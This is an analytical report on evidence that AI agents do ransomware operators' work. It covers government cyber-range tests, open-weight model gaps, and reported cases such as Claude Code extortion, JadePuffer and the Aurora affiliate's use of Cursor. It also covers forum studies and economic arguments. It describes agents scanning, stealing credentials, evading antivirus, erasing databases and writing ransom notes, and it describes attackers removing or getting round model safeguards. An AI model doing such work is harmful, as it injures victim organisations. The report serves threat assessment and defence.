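The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and agents aren't penalised for actions that would trigger security alerts. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines but nobody to respond to it, and AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. On the university network, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

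For this reason, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A median run of 15 hours would give such a team plenty of time to notice something.

Many organisations have no team of defenders, though. After the April test, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access. Companies like these are roughly the extra victims that cheap labour would make worth attacking, so the lack of defenders in the test is fairly realistic for them. Haigh also thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many live networks.

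The Zero Energy range also lacks the cloud services that most real companies use to manage logins. It has no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in a company. Old machines probably make an attacker's work easier, and unfamiliar cloud services may make it harder, so it isn't clear whether the test results overstate or understate how well agents would do against a real company.

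AISI also gave the agents a single clear objective. This resembles real attacks, in which ransomware operators nearly always want control of the whole network. The harder judgements come afterwards, when operators must work out which systems the business can't do without and where it keeps its backups. The ranges don't test those judgements, and they don't include victims who negotiate or pay. Most victims would refuse to pay even if the intrusion were perfect.

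Researchers are starting to add defenders to their tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a test in which an AI attacker works through the same network with and without AI defenders, to measure how much the defenders achieve. AISI also plans to add active defences to its tests. A success rate against even a mediocre defender would be more useful for this question than another perfect score on a network without defenders.

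Some of the tests' limits cause them to underestimate agents. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget and a person steering the agent could each improve the Zero Energy results. A ransomware group would probably supply the person, since an operator who checks on ten agents and helps the ones that are stuck can still handle far more intrusions than one working by hand.

### The models that criminals can get

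AISI switched off the Astra models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past those safeguards and avoid the company's monitoring. Criminals can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and run them privately, without company monitoring.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks that each test one skill, the two Chinese models it covers had similar gaps. GLM-5.2 matched models released 4 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released 5 months earlier. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, found a similar gap in general ability, rating GLM-5.2, released in June, about level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

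GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with a model almost 7 months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also 7 months older and was not among the best models even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this kind of work is therefore longer than the headline estimate. This comparison is more relevant to ransomware, although AISI treats it as weaker evidence because there are only a few ranges.

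A full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models. Open-weight models can't yet finish even one run in ten. Once one can, the computing for each completed intrusion might cost from $12 to several hundred dollars.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to the recent jumps, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview's April result by November 2026, and would match the Zero Energy result by about July 2027. AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match these results. The jumps may depend on methods or computing power that the makers of open models don't have.

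Beginners may already be able to hack with AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on hacking puzzles that the research organisation RAND had earlier given to people with chatbots from August 2025. Those people had eight hours and almost never solved the harder puzzles. Claude Code, an agent running two publicly available Claude models, solved every puzzle in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. It needed hardly any guidance, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

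One of the models was Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 matches on AISI's short tasks. So by the summer of 2026, a free model could probably do much of what those people had failed to do a year earlier. Solving puzzles is far easier than breaking into company networks, but many of LockBit's newer recruits were beginners too, and some may have failed at tasks of about this difficulty.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved it time and money. A company that removes an intruder without repairing all the damage could therefore be cheaper for the next agent to attack.

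The lag also matters less if criminals can use closed models. FulcrumSec claimed to have used a stolen OpenAI key, and real intrusions have also involved closed models. An intruder who charges runs to a victim's account doesn't care whether each one costs $1 or $168, though the model's provider can still notice and cut him off.

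## Reported attacks in which AI did the operator's work

Criminals started handing operators' work to language models in 2025, well before any model could finish The Last Ones. These cases don't provide a success rate, because nobody counts the networks where an agent failed. But they involve real victims, so they can show how many victims one person handled and whether any paid.

### Seventeen organisations in a month

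Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code in a data-only extortion campaign. In about a month, the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude worked on every stage of the attacks. It scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weak ones, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks and copied data. When antivirus software caught a tool, Claude wrote a different version. It then went through the stolen files and used each victim's finances to work out a ransom. Claude also wrote the ransom notes, which cited exact financial figures, employee numbers and the regulations for the victim's industry. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

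The criminal supplied a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and rules for ranking targets. Anthropic says Claude still made many of the decisions, including how to get into a network and which data to take. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the criminal worked. If the criminal worked full-time for a month, or 160 hours, that would be a little over nine hours per organisation, close to the eight hours the worked example assumes once agents do most of the work.

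That comparison favors the agent. The campaign didn't involve dealing with backups or encrypting data. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 17 organizations received a ransom demand, and it mentions no payments.

One person may also be able to attack 17 victims a month without an agent. Iofikdis, the "very busy" LockBit affiliate, reported seven new victims in 12 days, which is about the same rate. Some of his victims were small, and other people may have done part of the work. But he probably didn't study each company's accounts before naming a price. In Anthropic's case, the agent's more obvious contribution was individual attention to each victim, which criminals working by hand mostly skip.

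Only Anthropic has the logs. The instructions, summaries and ransom notes it published are simulated examples, so outsiders have no original material to check.

### Six hundred firewalls, few networks

Amazon reported a much larger number in early 2026. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attackers used models from at least two companies. (FortiBleed, which went after the same make of firewall, became public about four months later.)

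Some of the 600 firewalls belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer than 600 victims. The attackers got in by trying common passwords on login pages exposed to the internet, which ordinary scripts can do. Assured (2026) reports that one of the attackers' tools scanned thousands of remote-access gateways in parallel, and that its logs covered more than 2,500 potential targets. The attackers used AI to write such tools, help sort the stolen firewall settings and draw up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates.

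The attackers did much worse once they were inside. The models gave them technically correct commands, but the attackers had to carry out the plans themselves, and they couldn't adapt when a network differed from what the plan assumed or work out why an attack had failed. Their notes record repeated failures because victims had patched a service or closed a port. In one case, they sent a model the complete internal map of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach the machines they had failed to break into. When a network was well defended, they usually moved on to an easier one.

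The attackers took over the account systems of "multiple organizations" (AWS doesn't say how many) and went after backup servers, which often precedes ransomware. AWS reports no encryption, ransom demands or payments.

So AI gave a low-skilled attacker hundreds of accesses, which groups such as The Gentlemen already have in excess. It helped much less with the stage where Kunder's people were stuck. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* similarly concludes that AI makes large campaigns more efficient but doesn't replace technical skill. That conclusion is fair for this campaign, in which models mostly advised people and wrote tools for them, but it may not hold for an agent that reads the error message itself.

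### JadePuffer: a fast repair and a useless ransom note

On 1 July 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig published what Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", in which a language model runs the whole extortion operation.

The agent broke into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords and keys, then attacked a second server, which held a company's production database and the settings for its online services. It created an administrator account for itself on the second server, but the login failed, probably because it had stored a blank instead of the password.

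Twelve seconds later, the agent was testing two explanations at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it sent a 15-line correction that deleted the account and recreated it correctly, and the next login worked. It then encrypted all 1,342 records of the services' settings, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and erased whole databases. When one deletion failed because of links between databases, it found the cause and worked around it.

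The FortiGate attackers lacked this ability, which could save a lot of labour. Clark counts more than 600 separate pieces of code. If a person had spent five minutes writing each one and reading the result, the work would have taken 50 hours, although a skilled operator would have needed far fewer steps.

However, people had already done some of the most important work. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark later clarified that a human set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. When the agent reached the database server, it already had the password to the server's most powerful account, and Sysdig doesn't know where that password came from. A ransomware operator normally has to work through a network to get that much control. JadePuffer is therefore good evidence that an agent can recover from errors, but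 weak evidence that it can take over a company when it starts with little access.

The victim also couldn't have recovered the settings by paying, because the agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) reports that NCC Group, another security company, thinks it unclear whether the loss of the key was deliberate. According to a comment in its code, the agent had copied the databases elsewhere before erasing them, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

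The model may have reproduced the payment address from its training data, because Bitcoin's developer documentation uses the same address as an example. But the address is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. Clark can't tell whether the model or the human supplied it. If the model did, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. Those transactions don't show that a JadePuffer victim paid, and nobody has reported a payment.

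In October, Brandefense (2026), a threat-intelligence company, still noted that the case rested on a single vendor's research and had no official or independent confirmation. Sysdig hasn't named the victim. Clark mentions text "planted" on the target and a stolen file caught "inside the jail", which suggests that the first machine was a decoy. If so, Sysdig knows about the second server mainly from the code the agent sent to it, not from the company that owned it.

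JadePuffer has one known extortion victim, so it is not evidence that one person can extort more victims with AI. It is an example of an attack that caused harm but earned no revenue.

### A coding assistant inside company networks

The Aurora group, also written Aur0ra, is a more conventional ransomware business, and agents seem to have been more useful to it. CloudSEK (2026) found the working files of one Russian-speaking affiliate on a publicly accessible server. Between April and July 2026, the affiliate got into more than 20 organisations in nine countries. At 17 of them, it either controlled accounts for the whole network or could work on the network's machines directly. Four later appeared on Aurora's leak site.

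At least one victim paid. CloudSEK used a key inside the affiliate's ransomware to access a finished negotiation, and traced the payment with TRM Labs, which follows cryptocurrency transactions. The wallet that the affiliate had given the victim held 7 bitcoin, which CloudSEK thinks came from several victims.

The affiliate used Cursor, an AI assistant for programmers that can run commands. Gambit Security, another threat-intelligence company, studied the session records, which show that Cursor was using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the affiliate used Cursor against ten victims between 8 April and 26 May, for tasks such as exploring the network, and that it didn't always succeed. According to OODA Loop, Reuters put the number of confirmed breaches at at least seven.

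Sophos gives the clearest account of who did what, as reported in Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026). The attackers gave the agents logins, targets and objectives. The agents then mapped the network, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further input. In some networks they gained control of every account, and three of those victims later appeared on the leak site. People still carried out the initial break-in and deployed the ransomware.

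This is the best evidence so far that agents can do the central part of an operator's job in attacks that lead to real extortion. The agents weren't working entirely alone, though. One operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try "less noisy" methods. Agents didn't need that caution in AISI's ranges, where noise carried no penalty.

It is harder to tell whether the agents brought the affiliate more victims. The Aurora affiliate's 20 organisations in about four months come to five a month, compared with a little over one a month for each of The Gentlemen's nine known members. But The Gentlemen's figure counts victims confirmed in the group's chats, while many of the affiliate's 20 may never have received a ransom demand. Counting only the four on the leak site gives one a month, no higher than the rate for each member of The Gentlemen, though that count may omit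 victims who paid quickly.

Comparing the affiliate's output before and after the switch to Cursor would be more informative, but the sources disagree about when the switch happened. CloudSEK places Cursor's active use in the "final weeks" of a record that ends in July, whereas Gambit's sessions begin on 8 April. If CloudSEK is right, the affiliate probably took over many of these networks without much help from it. Nobody has said whether an agent did the work in the attack on the victim who paid.

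The totals for Aurora shouldn't be added together, because Gambit and CloudSEK apparently worked from the same open directory, and some of the victims Sophos reported may be the same ones. UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory* (2026) mentions eight more victims, but Gambit attributes those to Aurora with only medium confidence.

### 3AM and the timing of retries

Baciu investigated an attack by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group, who was active in a group of British schools with shared IT from 10 to 19 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*, the attacker stole 40 finance-related files, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them. Nobody recovered an AI agent's files, and the evidence that the attacker used AI rests mostly on timing.

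On 13 September, the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds the attacker changed one part of it, and 47 seconds after that replaced it with a version for a different Windows tool. Across nine retries, the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however much the command changed. A person would normally need much longer for a complete rewrite than for a small edit, but a language model can produce either in about the same time.

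New tasks came more slowly. Earlier that day, simpler commands had arrived two to sixteen minutes apart, about as long as a person would need to read the output and think. Baciu therefore suggests that a person was choosing each task and a model was handling the retries. Some of the commands also look like a model's work. One tried to contact the schools' backup software with details that didn't match the manufacturer's manual, as though written from memory. The attacker also left numbered revisions of the same script.

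Nine retries are not many, and a practised operator with both versions of the command saved in a file could have pasted the second one within 47 seconds. The other signs make a model the more likely explanation. But Baciu's team never had access to the attacker's machine, so they can't say which model it was, where it ran, or whether a person was copying text between the model and the network.

A person who has to copy and paste every command from the AI is spared most of the thinking, but still has to sit at the keyboard and can't easily attack someone else at the same time. JadePuffer's steps during its repair came 11 to 19 seconds apart, and gaps of 40 seconds or more would leave time for copying and pasting.

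The most laborious step may have been joining the schools' separate account systems so that a login from one would work in the others. A single wrong detail on either side stops this from working. The attacker joined three systems and spread access across them in about three hours. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* adds that the attacker had searched shared folders for the names and network addresses of other schools, so one break-in could lead to several.

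The whole operation still took at least nine days, whereas some human operators finish in under an hour. Bitdefender couldn't determine how the attacker first got in, and neither it nor the press coverage mentions a payment. Bitdefender thinks the arrangement makes economic sense for attackers and expects more such attacks in 2027. The FortiBleed affiliates often labelled schools "not interesting", so an attack on schools fits the prediction that cheaper labour makes poorer targets worthwhile. But this case is weak evidence for that prediction, because ransomware groups were attacking schools long before they had agents.

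### Many intrusions at once

An affiliate who watches one agent work on one network saves effort but doesn't necessarily gain victims. Gaining victims requires running several intrusions at the same time. GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, was an early sign that this was possible. In Anthropic's words, quoted by Trend Micro, a state-linked group used Claude "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves". Anthropic counted about thirty targets, and the attackers got into only a handful. Spies don't need to encrypt anything or collect a ransom, so the campaign is evidence only about the intrusion stage.

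A stronger example became public in October 2026. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story, describes a hacker who used agents to attack the websites of online shops in four countries. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Within two or three weeks, the agents, which used a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded with over 100.

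A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so a hundred of them took about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. For these to fit into two or three weeks, roughly five to seven must have been running at a time, not counting failed attempts. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who found the campaign, estimates that it used $5,000 worth of tokens. That is about $50 per success or $4 per attempt, close to what the *Mako* agent spent on each of its test targets.

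In this case, one person clearly reached more victims, and the evidence is unusually good. Reuters identified victims from the hacker's own records, and several companies acknowledged an incident. But the agents broke into websites, which may not give access to a company's internal network. One company, SharkNinja, said its affected site held only product support information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker had taken, and it reports no extortion. A ransomware group could gain access to companies' systems cheaply this way, but some of that access would be useless to it.

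Gambit Security describes another case in which one person used AI against many organisations. The attacker started with Mexico's tax authority in late December 2025 and within a month had reached ten government bodies and a financial institution and taken about 150 gigabytes of data. The attacker was still closely involved, sending Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts, or about 90 for each organisation. There is no sign of a ransom in this case either.

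### More victims or only faster work

The table shows how far each attack got. The counts are the sources' own and don't all measure the same thing.

| Case | People | Reported count | Period | Furthest stage reported | Payment reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code | Apparently one | At least 17 organisations | About a month | Data stolen, ransom demanded | None |
| FortiGate campaign | One or a few | Over 600 firewalls | 39 days | Control of several networks | None |
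| JadePuffer | Unknown | One company | Not stated | Databases erased, ransom demanded | None |
| Aurora affiliate | One | Over 20 organisations | About four months | Four victims on the leak site | At least one |
| 3AM | Unknown | One group of schools | At least nine days | 37 machines encrypted | None |
| Attacks on online shops | One | Over 100 companies | Two to three weeks | Websites breached | None |

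The attacks that reached the most targets stopped at an early stage. One person with AI can get into hundreds of firewalls or a hundred websites in a few weeks. Among the attacks that included encryption, only those by the Aurora affiliate are known to have hit several organisations, and the affiliate's publicly known victims average about one a month. The extortion campaign of August 2025 is the best evidence that one person with an agent can extort many organisations in a short time, but it did not include encryption and has no known payment.

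Most of these cases are therefore better evidence that AI reduces attackers' work than that it increases the number of victims. In the Aurora intrusions, agents took over much of the hands-on work, and a model probably did some of it in the 3AM attack. But none of the sources records what the criminals did with the time they saved. They may have attacked more companies, worked shorter days or hired fewer people. The FortiGate attackers seem to have used AI mainly to make up for skills they lacked. That use could increase the number of attackers without increasing the number of victims per attacker.

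None of these cases includes a proper comparison with the same criminal working without AI, so readers could easily credit the model with work that scripts would have done anyway. FortiBleed's team checked thousands of logins with ordinary tools. If the FortiGate attackers had found a decent password-testing script instead of having a model write one, they might have got into nearly as many firewalls.

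### How these cases came to light

Security companies supplied most of this evidence, and their advice tends to match what they sell. Clark recommends the kind of monitoring that Sysdig offers, and Bitdefender advises schools to put security software on every machine. Gambit's account of the Mexican breach appears in an announcement that it had raised $61 million. The findings may still be true, and much of the advice is sensible. But a security company gains more from reporting "the first AI-run attack" than "another attack by someone with good scripts", so the technical details deserve more trust than such labels.

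Labels of AI involvement often prove wrong or overstated when checked. Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that had been tagged for AI involvement, and confirmed that attackers had used AI in only 34. Clark's "end-to-end" label also needed qualifying after he explained what the human had done.

Some reports describe what an agent could do without showing that it did it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes instructions for an agent that was supposed to carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval, using other people's models so that its owner paid nothing. Symantec caught the instructions with a decoy that didn't run the attacker's tools. The instructions are good evidence of what someone intended, but they don't add to the number of known victims.

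The cases are also far from a random sample. The FortiGate attackers, the Aurora affiliate and the hacker who went after online shops all left their own servers open to the internet. Careless criminals may be less skilled than average, in which case these attacks understate what a competent group can do with the same models. Investigators also recognise AI partly by traces such as chatty comments and numbered drafts. A group that deletes the comments and runs an open-weight model on its own hardware would look much like any other fast intruder.

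Publicized cases, however, make agents look more reliable than they are, because an attack in which an agent explores a network for a day and fails is unlikely to get publicity. The FortiGate attackers' notes are valuable because they record the failures as well.

The cases also provide little evidence of how often agents reveal their presence, a figure the controlled tests also lacked. Arete says that ARTEX, an open-source attack agent that the FBI warned about in November 2026, generates a lot of activity that can set off alerts, but works so fast that defenders have little time to respond.

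## How widely ransomware criminals use AI agents

Researchers can't judge how common such attacks are from individual cases, so some have studied what criminals write to each other and what they sell, and others have asked victims.

### What criminals discuss on forums

The largest study of this kind is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language requests). The search returned 97,895 threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025.

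Software sorted the threads into topics, and two of the researchers read 3,203 of them. They chose 600 at random and had a language model pick the rest for their relevance to AI coding. Without the random samples, AI coding would have looked far more common on the forums than it was.

Researchers found almost no discussion of using coding assistants or agents to scale up ransomware. Nobody seemed to be selling AI services that would set up criminals' servers or cash out their profits, and the researchers saw no credible account of a model finding a new software flaw. AI saved experienced programmers some time on ordinary code, but beginners mostly did better with ready-made scripts. AI had spread furthest in businesses already heavily automated, such as spam websites and social media bots.

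A second sample, up to 10 July 2026, brought the total to 175,290 threads. About 77,000 of these came from the last seven months, roughly four times the earlier monthly rate, though growth in the archive could explain the increase. The researchers describe mass adoption of Claude for coding from January 2026, but people still used it mainly for ordinary programming, and the agents they discussed mostly did dull administrative work. Some announced a finished AI-built product and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

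The study also treats running automation at scale as a skill separate from programming. People who run large numbers of fake social media accounts advise each other to start slowly, vary the timing and test on accounts they don't mind losing. A model can write the posts, but somebody still has to keep the platform from noticing that one person controls all the accounts.

A ransomware group with a hundred agents would presumably need some of the same skill. Its task may be easier, though, because many small companies have nobody watching their networks, while social media companies constantly look for bots. An intruder may also need to go unnoticed for less than a day, whereas a fake account has to survive for months.

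The researchers think model safeguards have also slowed criminals down. After 2024, forum members complained that tricks for getting round the safeguards seldom worked for more than a week. Safeguards seem to be a smaller obstacle for ransomware groups. The Aurora attackers used models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot to work on their intrusions, according to Help Net Security.

### What the forums miss

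Anyone can join the forums in the study, and the researchers warn that they give little insight into closed groups or larger criminal operations. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on ransomware. The Aurora affiliate was using Cursor during the period of the second sample, but investigators learned of it from an exposed server rather than a forum.

In July 2026, researchers at Cybernews came across a server belonging to an affiliate of The Gentlemen, holding 3.1 terabytes of data stolen from more than 30 companies. ETN's *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla* reports that the affiliate typically gave an open-source agent called Hermes a working login and the address of a company's GitLab server, which stores source code. The agent adapted its attack scripts to the company and copied the data out. It could work on several companies at once. A model then wrote a report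 on how to pressure the victim and estimated how much the company might pay. The affiliate didn't encrypt anything, and ETN mentions no payments.

The agent ran on DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the open-weight models that did poorly on AISI's simulated company network. Stealing from a server with a valid login is much easier than taking over a whole network, so a criminal can use a weaker model for data-only extortion. Running the model cost $0.40 to $4 per company, not counting the logins and servers.

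The forum study argues that if agents were working well for criminals, somebody would be selling tools or guides on the forums, as happened with earlier innovations. That is a reasonable argument about tools that criminals have to build themselves, but a market in criminal tools won't develop if ordinary ones are good enough. The Aurora affiliate used a commercial coding assistant, and The Gentlemen's affiliate used free software. The study also describes people asking for AI-driven web bots and being told to use the AI companies' own agents.

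Ransomware groups have also become harder to observe. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes the security firm Bitsight's study of 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Discussion of AI grew by 45%. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, probably in part because of police takedowns and moves to closed channels.

So the lack of discussion on the forums is good evidence that ransomware agents had not become common among small-time criminals by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that they were uncommon among the affiliates who carry out most of the damaging attacks.

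### Why change a method that pays?

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl give a different reason to doubt that agents will spread quickly. In their 2026 commentary for RUSI, they argue that criminals seldom innovate for the sake of it. So many organisations are badly defended that the supply of potential victims is effectively unlimited, and a gang that makes money from phishing emails has little reason to stop sending them. Criminals change their methods when doing so raises profits, or when better defences or some other change has reduced their profits.

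Lyne and MacColl base this on the history of ransomware. The attacks that became so profitable in the late 2010s used much the same techniques as banking malware from nearly a decade earlier. But criminals had changed how they ran the business, including by specialising, building brands and carrying out attacks by hand. Using skilled operators was therefore one of the innovations that made ransomware profitable.

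They conclude from this that AI models that find new software flaws are unlikely to cause many more ransomware attacks, because access to victims never limited the number of attacks. Cl0p, for example, seems to have struggled to manage the victims it already had from the MOVEit thefts. They also conclude that criminals are unlikely to adopt autonomous agents widely unless their existing methods become much less profitable.

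They expect AI to matter first in the use of stolen data. Criminals might eventually offer, as a service, the kind of analysis that FulcrumSec has used to pressure victims. They might also sell data long after the original attack. When British police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found that the group had never deleted stolen data, even for victims who paid. A criminal marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened in March 2026 to make money from such data. If it succeeds, attackers will still earn something from victims who refuse to pay, and small victims will become more attractive.

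The argument that ransomware groups are short of labour depends on the claim that access was never the limit. Operators can be the scarce input only if there are more networks to attack than people to attack them. (The Gentlemen's members did complain of a lack of accesses, but they lacked networks that somebody had already sorted and opened up.) RUSI also accepts that organisational constraints limit ransomware groups today and that agents might loosen them. The disagreement is about whether groups have enough reason to use agents, and whether they could make money from the extra victims.

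A ransomware group whose existing methods are profitable could still gain by using agents. In the worked example, a small victim brings in $9,000 on average, and an agent that succeeds 60% of the time costs about $3,600 per completed intrusion, including access. That leaves about $5,400 per victim, regardless of how much the group's other attacks earn.

But somebody has to set up the agents. Suppose that takes a skilled operator 12 weeks, or 480 hours. The same operator could have carried out six attacks on large victims in that time, worth $75,000 each, so the setup costs the group $450,000 in lost ransoms. The group would need ransoms from more than 80 small victims to make that back.

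The worked example puts Lyne and MacColl's argument into numbers and supports it up to a point. Successful groups have a reason to wait, while beginners with no income lose nothing by experimenting. Established groups would also have less to lose if ransoms fell, and Mandiant saw signs of falling profitability in 2025. But once its agents worked, the group in the example could attack 80 small victims in a month. The cost of setting up the agents would therefore delay adoption rather than prevent it, and the delay would be shorter if somebody else had already built the tools.

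The forecast was partly right about the Gentlemen's affiliate, which used AI to exploit stolen data and gave up encryption. But the affiliate also used an AI agent to steal the data, when older methods still worked well enough for the group to claim about 700 victims in a year. An affiliate can choose to use an agent without waiting for the rest of the group.

### Faster work or a different business

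In December 2025, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, also concluded in *LLMs & Ransomware* that language models were accelerating ransomware without fundamentally changing it. SentinelLABS saw gains in speed, volume and the range of languages that criminals could work in, though it gave no figures for them, and it saw no new kinds of attack. It also warned that outsiders know very little about how criminals use models, because the evidence comes mostly from AI companies' own reports and, more rarely, from traces that victims find.

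A group that saves operator hours may be able to attack more victims with the same techniques, so this assessment is less reassuring than it sounds. SentinelLABS similarly notes that a well-resourced group could have performed each step of the 2025 extortion campaign run with Claude Code, but the automated version needed far fewer people.

In *AI and Ransomware*, Black Kite expects mid-tier groups to gain most from AI, since the top groups already have operators, translators and infrastructure. It thinks the near-term danger is semi-automated attacks, in which people still choose the targets and negotiate.

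ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, based on sources up to 7 August 2026, comes closest to stating the labour argument outright. ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company, thinks a shortage of expertise has very likely been the main limit on ransomware supply for years. Most affiliates are competent at one or two stages of an attack and need instructions or help with the rest. An agent that can link the stages would therefore let more people run an attack.

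ZeroFox nevertheless expects the best-known groups to hold back from full automation. Their income depends on victims trusting them to restore files, and early AI-built ransomware has a bad record on this. Sicarii, for example, reportedly shipped in 2026 with an AI-introduced bug that made files unrecoverable even with the right decryption tool. This problem may not last long, since JadePuffer's operator returned about three weeks later with ransomware that no longer lost the key.

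ZeroFox predicts that inexperienced criminals will experiment with AI agents in public and get caught, while established groups will develop agents privately and use them once they are reliable. If so, the attacks that come to light will make the technology look less capable than it is. The prediction is hard to test because outsiders can't distinguish a group that hides its agents well from one that has none.

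ZeroFox estimates that new criminal methods usually take 12 to 18 months to spread from one operator to most affiliates. Double extortion, which a group called Maze pioneered in late 2019, had spread to at least 15 ransomware families by the end of 2020. If the 12 to 18 months began with JadePuffer in July 2026, agents would be in wide use between mid-2027 and early 2028. But double extortion may have been easier to copy, since a group needed only a website and the stolen files.

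### Whether ransomware agents are for sale

As of August 2026, ZeroFox had not seen anyone selling a packaged kit for agent-run ransomware, or an "autonomous pentest agent", on any criminal market it could reach. Criminals were buying chatbots without safeguards for about $50 a month, as well as stolen access to commercial models. ZeroFox would take the first such kit on a reputable forum as the sign that agents are about to spread widely.

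That finding no longer holds as stated. On a restricted forum, Bitsight found a tool called MONST3R-AI, which its seller markets as an autonomous penetration-testing platform. According to Help Net Security, the buyer supplies a list of targets, a spending limit and stolen keys for commercial models, and the owners of the keys pay for the computing. Bitsight's study covers February to August, so the tool may already have been on sale where ZeroFox couldn't see it when ZeroFox was writing.

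The seller of MONST3R-AI claims that the tool found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 machines it scanned, but Bitsight couldn't verify this. Even if the claim is true, ransomware groups already have plenty of weaknesses to exploit. Nothing in the description suggests that MONST3R-AI can take over a company's network or find its backups.

Another product comes closer to doing the operator's work. @IT's *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える* reports that Trellix found an advertisement for APEX AI, a tool that buyers run on their own machines. It is supposed to take a company's web domain, rank the possible routes from first access to ransomware, and write the commands for each step. Trellix couldn't confirm that it works as advertised. As described, it produces a plan for a person to carry out, much like the plans the FortiGate attackers couldn't adapt when something went wrong.

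By October, criminals could buy something sold as an autonomous hacking agent, but there was still no verified product that would run a ransomware attack from gaining access to demanding a ransom. This is less reassuring than ZeroFox suggests, because the affiliates known to use agents didn't need to buy a kit. A ransomware group can also supply its own members. Sophos is highly confident that the Aurora group used AI to test whether its tools could evade security software, then gave similar technology to its associates.

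### What the 84% figure measures

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported a much more alarming estimate. The figure comes from a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries by Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that manage logins. All of them worked for organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026).

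Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes* (2026) breaks this figure down. Respondents said that the attackers had used AI in 40% of attacks, and that in another 44% they had exploited the victim's own AI systems, for example by manipulating an assistant with access to company files. A person could do the latter by hand, so more than half of the 84% doesn't show whether agents are replacing operators.

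The 40% figure doesn't measure how often AI agents replaced human operators either. An affiliate who had a chatbot translate a ransom note could count as having used AI, as could one whose agents took over the network. Victims also can't easily tell whether attackers used AI. In the 3AM case, investigators had to rely mostly on the number of seconds between commands to infer that a model was involved.

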